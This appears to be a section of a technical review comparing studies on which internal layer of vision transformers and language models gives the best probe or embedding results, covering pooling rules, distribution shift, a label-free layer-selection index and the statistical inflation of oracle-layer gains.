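Act is wider than the residual stream, with 4,096 numbers instead of 1,024 in the 307-million-parameter ViT, and a linear probe can do better on a wider vector because it has more numbers to use. To check whether width explained Act's better results, Odonnat and colleagues compared it with FC1, which has the same width. At the last layer of that ViT, probes averaged 68.2% on Act, 66.0% on the residual stream and 64.3% on FC1.

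This control is weaker than it looks because FC1 is a linear function of LN2. Its 4,096 values are computed from only 1,024, and a linear probe on LN2 can compute anything that a linear probe on FC1 can. The activation function creates features that are not linear functions of LN2. A fairer comparison would pass LN2 through a layer of the same width with random weights and an activation function, which would show how much of the benefit depends on trained weights.

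Averaging may also favour Act. Suppose a neuron responds to beaks, and its values before activation at four patches are 3, −1, −1 and −1. They average to zero, the same as for an image where all four values are zero. After max(0, x), the first image averages 0.75 and the second still averages zero, so the average now reflects the beak. This explanation applies only to the November study, because the March study used a single token.

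The choice of token seems to matter about as much as the choice of layer. The two studies share nine datasets and apparently the same 86-million-parameter ViT. On eight of the nine datasets, the averaged patch tokens at the last layer in the November study scored higher than the CLS token at its best layer in the March study, for example 75.0% to 69.6% on CIFAR-100. Differences in preprocessing may explain some of the gap.

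### Distribution shift as a rival explanation

Skean and colleagues probed for ImageNet classes in models whose pretraining data included ImageNet. In March, Odonnat and colleagues argued that this is why the last layer performed best. They suggest that layers near the output specialise in the pretraining images and labels, and transfer less well to data that differ from them. They called this distribution shift the primary cause of the decline in performance in deeper layers.

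Their main evidence was a set of curves showing accuracy at each layer of the 86-million-parameter ViT, before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the last layers did well on photographs of flowers but were less accurate than the middle layers on images with reduced contrast and, more clearly, on images with speckle noise. After fine-tuning on each dataset, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

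The curves after fine-tuning would look like this whatever caused the original decline. As with ResNet-50 in the first section, the probes then test for the training labels, which favours the last layer. Fine-tuning also removes the mismatches in both labels and images. The curves before fine-tuning are better evidence of the cause. CIFAR-10 and its damaged versions have the same ten classes, so a mismatch in labels cannot explain why the last layers do worse on the damaged images.

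### Harder datasets and damaged images

In the November study, Odonnat and colleagues looked for the same pattern across all 18 datasets. They measured transfer difficulty by the average error of probes on the last layer's residual stream. The oracle gain rose with difficulty (Spearman rank correlation of 0.87).

Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If the last layer is already 99.6% accurate, no other layer can gain more than 0.4 points. Dividing each gain by the errors that were left to remove gives a different picture, here for the 307-million-parameter DINOv2:

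| Dataset | Last-layer accuracy | Oracle gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 97.4% | 1.0 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.0% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 70.3% | 6.5 | 22% |
| Quickdraw (doodles) | 59.6% | 8.4 | 21% |
| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | 4.8% | 5.4 | 6% |

The share of errors removed does not rise with difficulty. In the ViT of the same size, it falls from 54% on EuroSAT to 3% on RxRx1. The percentage removed is unreliable when the original error is very small, so these figures do not establish that the share falls with difficulty, but they make the correlation of 0.87 weaker support for the distribution-shift explanation than it appears. Difficulty is also an imprecise measure of distribution shift, because a dataset can be hard for other reasons, such as ambiguous labels or a large number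 of classes (RxRx1 has 1,139).

The test with damaged images is better controlled because the models, the labels and the probes' training data stayed the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with five kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise, at three levels of severity. As the damage got worse, the oracle gain increased and the best layer moved earlier in the network. The gain could have increased because damage leaves more room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why the best layer moved.

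This result shows that a change in the images can favour earlier layers. However, the change here is between the probe's training and test images, while the argument about pretraining concerns the difference between the model's pretraining data and the images it is later used on. A probe trained on damaged images could adapt to them.

To test the link with pretraining, Odonnat and colleagues compared the four families. The gains were smaller in families that had processed more image tokens, with totals ranging from 0.25 trillion for ViT to 3.9 trillion for DINOv3. Pretraining on more data might leave fewer images unfamiliar to a model, but the families also differ in objective, architecture and data quality. Odonnat and colleagues call these findings "observational, not causal", which is more cautious than the March paper. Raghu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of data by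 training the same large ViTs on either JFT-300M or ImageNet alone. Probes on the middle layers were about 30 percentage points more accurate with JFT-300M. A larger dataset therefore improves the middle layers too, and need not narrow their lead over the last layer.

### Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar tasks

The last layer of the Perception Encoder model PE core does well at classification and badly at tracking because the contrastive loss rewards a summary of the whole image but not keeping track of each patch. Consistent with this, Bolya and colleagues found that performance declined less in the late layers on tasks closer to the pretraining objective. Distribution shift does not account for the results, since the tracking and depth tests use ordinary videos and pictures of rooms, which should resemble some of the billions of web images the model was trained on.

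The two explanations are compatible if the last layers are mainly specialized for reducing the pretraining loss on the pretraining data. The last layers can then do worse than earlier layers when either the images or the task changes. Next-patch prediction would be one of several such cases, since naming an object is very different from producing pixels.

Autoregression isn't necessary for an early peak, since contrastive, supervised and self-supervised models all have one on some tasks. But it may contribute, because AIM peaked early even on ImageNet, where the other four models did not, and unfamiliar images don't obviously explain why. Its successor AIMv2 also learns to generate patches in sequence, yet its average oracle gain in the November study was 1.8 points at 307 million parameters, compared with 2.4 for DINOv2 and 4.4 for ViT. But AIMv2 has a separate decoder for generation, so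 its encoder may not have to use its last layers to predict pixels.

None of these studies includes a vision model built on state-space layers, such as Vision Mamba or VMamba. Those models pass information between patches by scanning the image in fixed orders, and the results for ViTs may not apply to them.

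## Does the final layer give the best text embedding?

In image models, the best layer depends on both the images and the task. For text, researchers can test each layer on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tasks such as sorting customer messages by intent, grouping papers by subject and rating how similar two sentences are. Some tasks involve training a small classifier on the embeddings. The rest compare the embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity, without training.

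### Gains of up to 16 points, and gains of about one

Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and LLM2Vec models on 32 English MTEB tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, which they describe as absolute. The best layer was often near the middle of the network.

Odonnat and colleagues found much smaller gains from depth alone. In the language half of their study, they tested nine newer models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the token states, excluding special tokens such as start markers, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the average. Their baseline was the residual stream after the last layer. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they instead used the residual stream at 60% depth or the normalised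 copy of it that enters that layer's feedforward network. The last column shows the change for the oracle choice among all layers and all eight vectors inside each layer.

| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% | Normalised state at 60% | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
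| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Moving down the residual stream to 60% depth gained about half a point on average. Even choosing the best residual-stream layer for each model using the test scores gained only about 1.1 points. The normalised state at 60% depth gained 2.44 points.

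Most of the improvement came from changing both the layer and the vector taken from it, and normalisation alone doesn't explain the difference. In eight of the nine models, choosing the best vector inside the last layer gained no more than choosing the best layer of the residual stream.

### Why the sizes differ

The normalised state may do better because normalisation gives every token's state a similar length, so no token dominates the average. Suppose one text has the token states (10, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (10, 0) and (0, −1). Their averages are (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we first scale every state to length 1, the averages become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the similarity falls to 0.

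A linear classifier could separate these two texts either way, using the sign of the second number. But in practice, a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights, or with early stopping, does better when the useful number isn't tiny compared with the others. So part of the gain may come from an easier fit rather than extra information. The effect on similarity search could be larger, because the similarity scores themselves change, but Odonnat and colleagues tested only classification.

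Leaving out special tokens doesn't always remove the longest vector. Qwen models add no start marker by default, so a massive activation would form on the first ordinary token, which stays in the average. This might be why the two larger Qwen3 models gained the most from normalisation.

The tasks differ too. Only 10 of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks were classification. The other 22 compare embeddings directly, for sentence similarity (9), clustering (6), reranking (4) and deciding whether two texts match (3). Cosine similarity includes every direction in the embedding, whereas a classifier can give irrelevant directions zero weight. If the last layers enlarge the directions that determine the next word, this would harm comparisons between texts more than classification.

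That explanation is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. Rizwan and colleagues ran MTEB on every layer of newer Llama, Gemma and embedding models, and scores usually peaked in the last few layers, even on tasks that compare embeddings directly. Differences between the models may therefore matter as much as differences between the tasks. Skean and colleagues tested models including BERT and Pythia-410M, which are older and much smaller than most of the nine models in the table. Running the same 32 tasks on those nine models, with the same pooling, would help separate the two explanations.

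### Are the most compressed layers the best ones?

Skean and colleagues think the middle layers do well because compression filters out irrelevant detail. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues support this view with a replication on larger decoder-only models. On the same 32 tasks, scores peaked at 25–75% depth, where they were 10–20% higher than in early and late layers.

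This range falls within their compression phase, but that phase covers so much of the network that a peak almost anywhere except near the two ends would also fall within it. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is long in almost every layer, so low entropy can hardly single out the best one.

Rizwan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and text-pair matching, scores rose from the early layers, dipped at 40–60% depth, around the entropy minimum, and recovered near the final layer. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores generally rose but were very noisy.

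The two accounts overlap more than it seems. A curve that rises, dips and recovers can have good layers on both sides of the dip, some of which would lie between 25% and 75% depth. They differ on where the highest point is.

Pooling might explain part of it. Rizwan and colleagues define the average over every token of the input. If that includes a start marker with a massive activation, the marker would dominate the average in just those middle layers. The embeddings would then differ mostly by text length, because the marker's contribution is divided by the number of tokens. A marker with a norm of 1,000 adds a component of norm 100 to the average of a 10-token text, but only 50 to that of a 20-token text.

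Two results fit this explanation. In Rizwan and colleagues' triplet test, averaged embeddings often got worse in the middle layers, while last-token embeddings mostly stagnated or improved slowly. Odonnat and colleagues, who left out the markers, found no such weakness in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. In both families, the normalised states worked best at around 50% depth, in the middle of the supposed weak region.

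That explanation can't be complete, though. Rizwan and colleagues' probes for token identity also did worst in the middle layers, and those probes read one token at a time, without averaging. The team found a similar dip in KaLM, an embedding model with full attention whose entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. KaLM is built on Gemma 3 and may have inherited the dip from it, but embedding quality can evidently fall without a fall in entropy.

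In transformers, the entropy valley mainly reflects the length of one token's vector, so there is little reason to expect it to mark the best or worst layer.

### Pooling can matter more than depth

Batra and colleagues recorded where the best layer fell in 617 combinations of model, dataset, pooling rule and probe, mostly with small encoders. The results depended heavily on which vector the probe received:

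| Vector given to the probe | Best layer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the tokens | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| CLS token | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Combination of two sentence embeddings | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

An encoder's CLS token starts with the same vector for every text, so a probe on it at the input layer performs at chance. The token gains information about the text through attention, layer by layer. The average of the token vectors includes some information about every word from the start, which is often enough to recognise a news topic or a customer's request.

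The rows aren't directly comparable, because Batra and colleagues used the average only for classification, while the CLS row includes all four types of task. But the effect of pooling holds within classification. The best layer was in the last third of the network in 96 of their 143 classification runs (67%) that used the CLS token or the last token, compared with 42 of the 144 (29%) that used the average.

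The best layer was in the middle third of layers in only 28 of the 287 classification runs. For these models, "use a middle layer" would be poor advice for classification, whichever vector one chose.

Batra and colleagues also compared pooling rules on the same model, dataset and probe, using each rule's best layer. In classification, averaging the token vectors beat using the CLS token in 96.3% of cases, by a mean of 8.3 points. For comparison, moving from the last layer to the oracle layer gained 3.00 points in their 383 encoder runs. A developer who uses the CLS token for classification should probably change the pooling rule before trying a different layer.

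The average also beat the last token in all 36 comparisons, by a mean of 29.4 points. This is weak evidence about GPT-style models, because all the comparisons used models with an encoder, such as T5 and BART, where the last token has no special role. Batra and colleagues didn't test decoders on classification.

### Choosing a layer without labels

Finding the best layer normally takes labelled examples. Batra and colleagues propose an index that needs only the hidden states of unlabelled texts:

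G = R + C + S + P

They compute the four terms at every layer and choose the layer with the highest total. To make the terms comparable, they rescale each underlying measurement across the model's layers.

| Term | What raises it | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Singular values that depart from a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) | 1 |
| C | High effective rank | 2 |
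| S | A small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, and high intrinsic dimension | just under 3 |
| P | A depth close to 80% | 1 |

On the 383 encoder runs, choosing a layer with the index gained 1.20 points over using the last layer, or 40% of the oracle's 3.00-point gain. The chosen layer was the best one in 28.5% of runs and among the top three in 51.7%. The last layer was the best in 23.5% of runs and among the top three in 38.9%. Choosing by effective rank alone, the best single measure, gained less than half as much as using the index.

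The gain was 2.48 points for averaged tokens, 0.58 for the CLS token, and 0.11 for decoders, which Batra and colleagues tested only on multiple-choice questions.

The geometry seems to help little with sentence similarity. In the encoder runs on similarity, R, C and S were lower on average at the best layer than at the last. Only the depth term was higher, and the total was 0.41 higher at the last layer. In classification, all four terms were higher at the best layer. Across all model families, the index still gained 1.69 points on similarity tasks but remained 9.41 points behind the oracle.

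The depth term also affects the results more than its description as a "weak" preference suggests. Without it, the index's gain falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points. The term is proportional to d⁴(1 − d), where d is relative depth, so it peaks at 80% depth and is always zero at the last layer. The main results don't include an obvious comparison, which is to always take the layer at 80% depth without using geometry.

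The index has no fitted coefficients, but Batra and colleagues support its form with results from the same 383 runs. They tried dropping terms, doubling them and multiplying two of them together, and the published version did best. Its gain might therefore be smaller on new data. The 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54 points is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for this and because the runs share 12 models and 8 datasets.

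The index also beat the last layer in all four larger models tested outside the original set, by 0.89 points in Qwen3.5-4B, 2.78 in XLM-RoBERTa-large, 4.96 in Mamba-2.8B and 5.11 in DeBERTa-v3-large. Each figure is an average over only two or three datasets.

### How the best of many layers can be a lucky one

An oracle layer's advantage is partly luck. Suppose a model has 24 layers, and a classifier trained on any of them would be right on exactly 80% of all possible texts. On a test set of 500 texts, each layer's score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. If the layers' errors are independent, the highest of the 24 scores will be about 1.95 standard errors above 80% on average. A researcher would report a best layer at 83.5% and a gain of 3.5 points over the last one, even though all the layers are equally accurate.

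In a real model, the layers make many of the same mistakes, which makes the false gain smaller. A larger test set helps too:

| Texts in the test set | False gain, independent errors | False gain, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of labelled texts and report its score on another. In the example, the average gain would then be zero.

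This is less of a problem for results averaged over many tasks. Skean and colleagues plot each layer's average score over 32 tasks. Picking a single layer by that average reduces the noise by a factor of up to √32, or about 5.7, so luck could not produce a gain close to 16 points. Picking a separate layer for each task loses the benefit of averaging, so luck can again inflate the gain.

Batra and colleagues' oracle chooses a layer separately in each run. Averaging over 383 runs doesn't correct for this, because chance inflates the gain in every run. The true gain from using the best layer is therefore probably less than 3.00 points, and the index may recover more than 40% of it. The similarity results are especially vulnerable to this bias because one of the two similarity datasets, BIOSSES, has only 100 sentence pairs. The study's rule for datasets without a ready-made split would leave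 20 of those pairs for testing.

The 60% rule for language models has a milder version of the same problem. Odonnat and colleagues chose the normalised state and 60% depth after seeing the test scores of the nine models in the table. The best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and 50% for the other two families, and 60% is the midpoint. Since all nine models gained at least 2.0 points, the rule is unlikely to be a fluke, but a test on a new model family would be more convincing.

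### Embedding models and combinations of layers

With the normalised state at 60% depth, Gemma 3 4B matched GritLM-7B on the 24 classification tasks without fine-tuning. GritLM-7B was the second-best embedding model on the multilingual version of MTEB when that version came out in 2025. Gemma 3 12B matched EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model that Google derived from Gemma 3.

This is a good result for a model that wasn't trained to produce embeddings, but it isn't a reason to replace a dedicated embedding model. EmbeddingGemma has only about 300 million parameters, so it needs far less computation per text than the 12-billion-parameter model, even if the larger model stops at 60% depth. The comparison also leaves out search, the main use of embedding models.

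Training for embeddings usually moves the best layer towards the output, where the contrastive loss applies. In the two embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, scores stayed flat or rose slowly through the middle layers, then rose sharply. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

Instead of choosing a layer, one can combine several. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

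h = Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the embedding from layer ℓ and the weights s(ℓ) are learned from labelled data. Batra and colleagues tried this with the CLS token. On the same 191 runs, the average score was 68.3 for the mixture, 69.2 for the last layer, 69.7 for the layer their index chose and 71.5 for the oracle layer.

Other ways of combining layers may do better than the mixture, despite its poor score. Putting all the weight on the last layer would have given 69.2, so the training must have settled on weights that worked less well on new texts. HalluTracer, which averages the outputs of truth probes at every layer, worked well. Odonnat and colleagues point to methods that select individual features from many layers or apply attention across them, and suggest that their own results could help decide which vectors to include. Joining the vectors end to end keeps everything, but 24 layers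 of 1,024 numbers make an embedding of 24,576 numbers, which takes a lot of space to store for millions of documents.

### Generation, classification and similarity search

The final layer is the right one for generating text. The model's output matrix was trained on that layer's output, and in tests by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, next-word predictions kept improving up to the final layer.

For classification, the last layer is often not the best choice. A developer with labelled examples can find a better one with little computation, because one pass through the model gives the hidden states of every layer and a linear classifier trains quickly. For a decoder, a sensible starting point is the normalised state at 60% depth, averaged over ordinary tokens. Odonnat and colleagues found that it beat the last layer on 21 of the 24 tasks when they averaged over models, and in 77.8% of the 216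 individual combinations of model and task. In the other combinations, the last layer did at least as well, so checking the choice on held-out data is worthwhile. Using an earlier layer also saves computation, since the layers above it don't need to run. In 84 of the 383 encoder runs, the layer selected using Batra and colleagues' index was in the first fifth of the network, and accuracy in those runs was on average 2.30 points higher than at the last layer.

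For similarity search, the evidence doesn't support always taking embeddings from the same depth in a general-purpose language model. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers did better on a set of tasks that included sentence similarity and reranking but not retrieval (finding relevant documents in a large collection). Rizwan and colleagues included retrieval and found that the highest scores were usually near the top of the network. Using an embedding model's intended output is the safer default. Its last few layers are worth comparing on real queries before building a search index, because changing the layer later requires recomputing every document's embedding.
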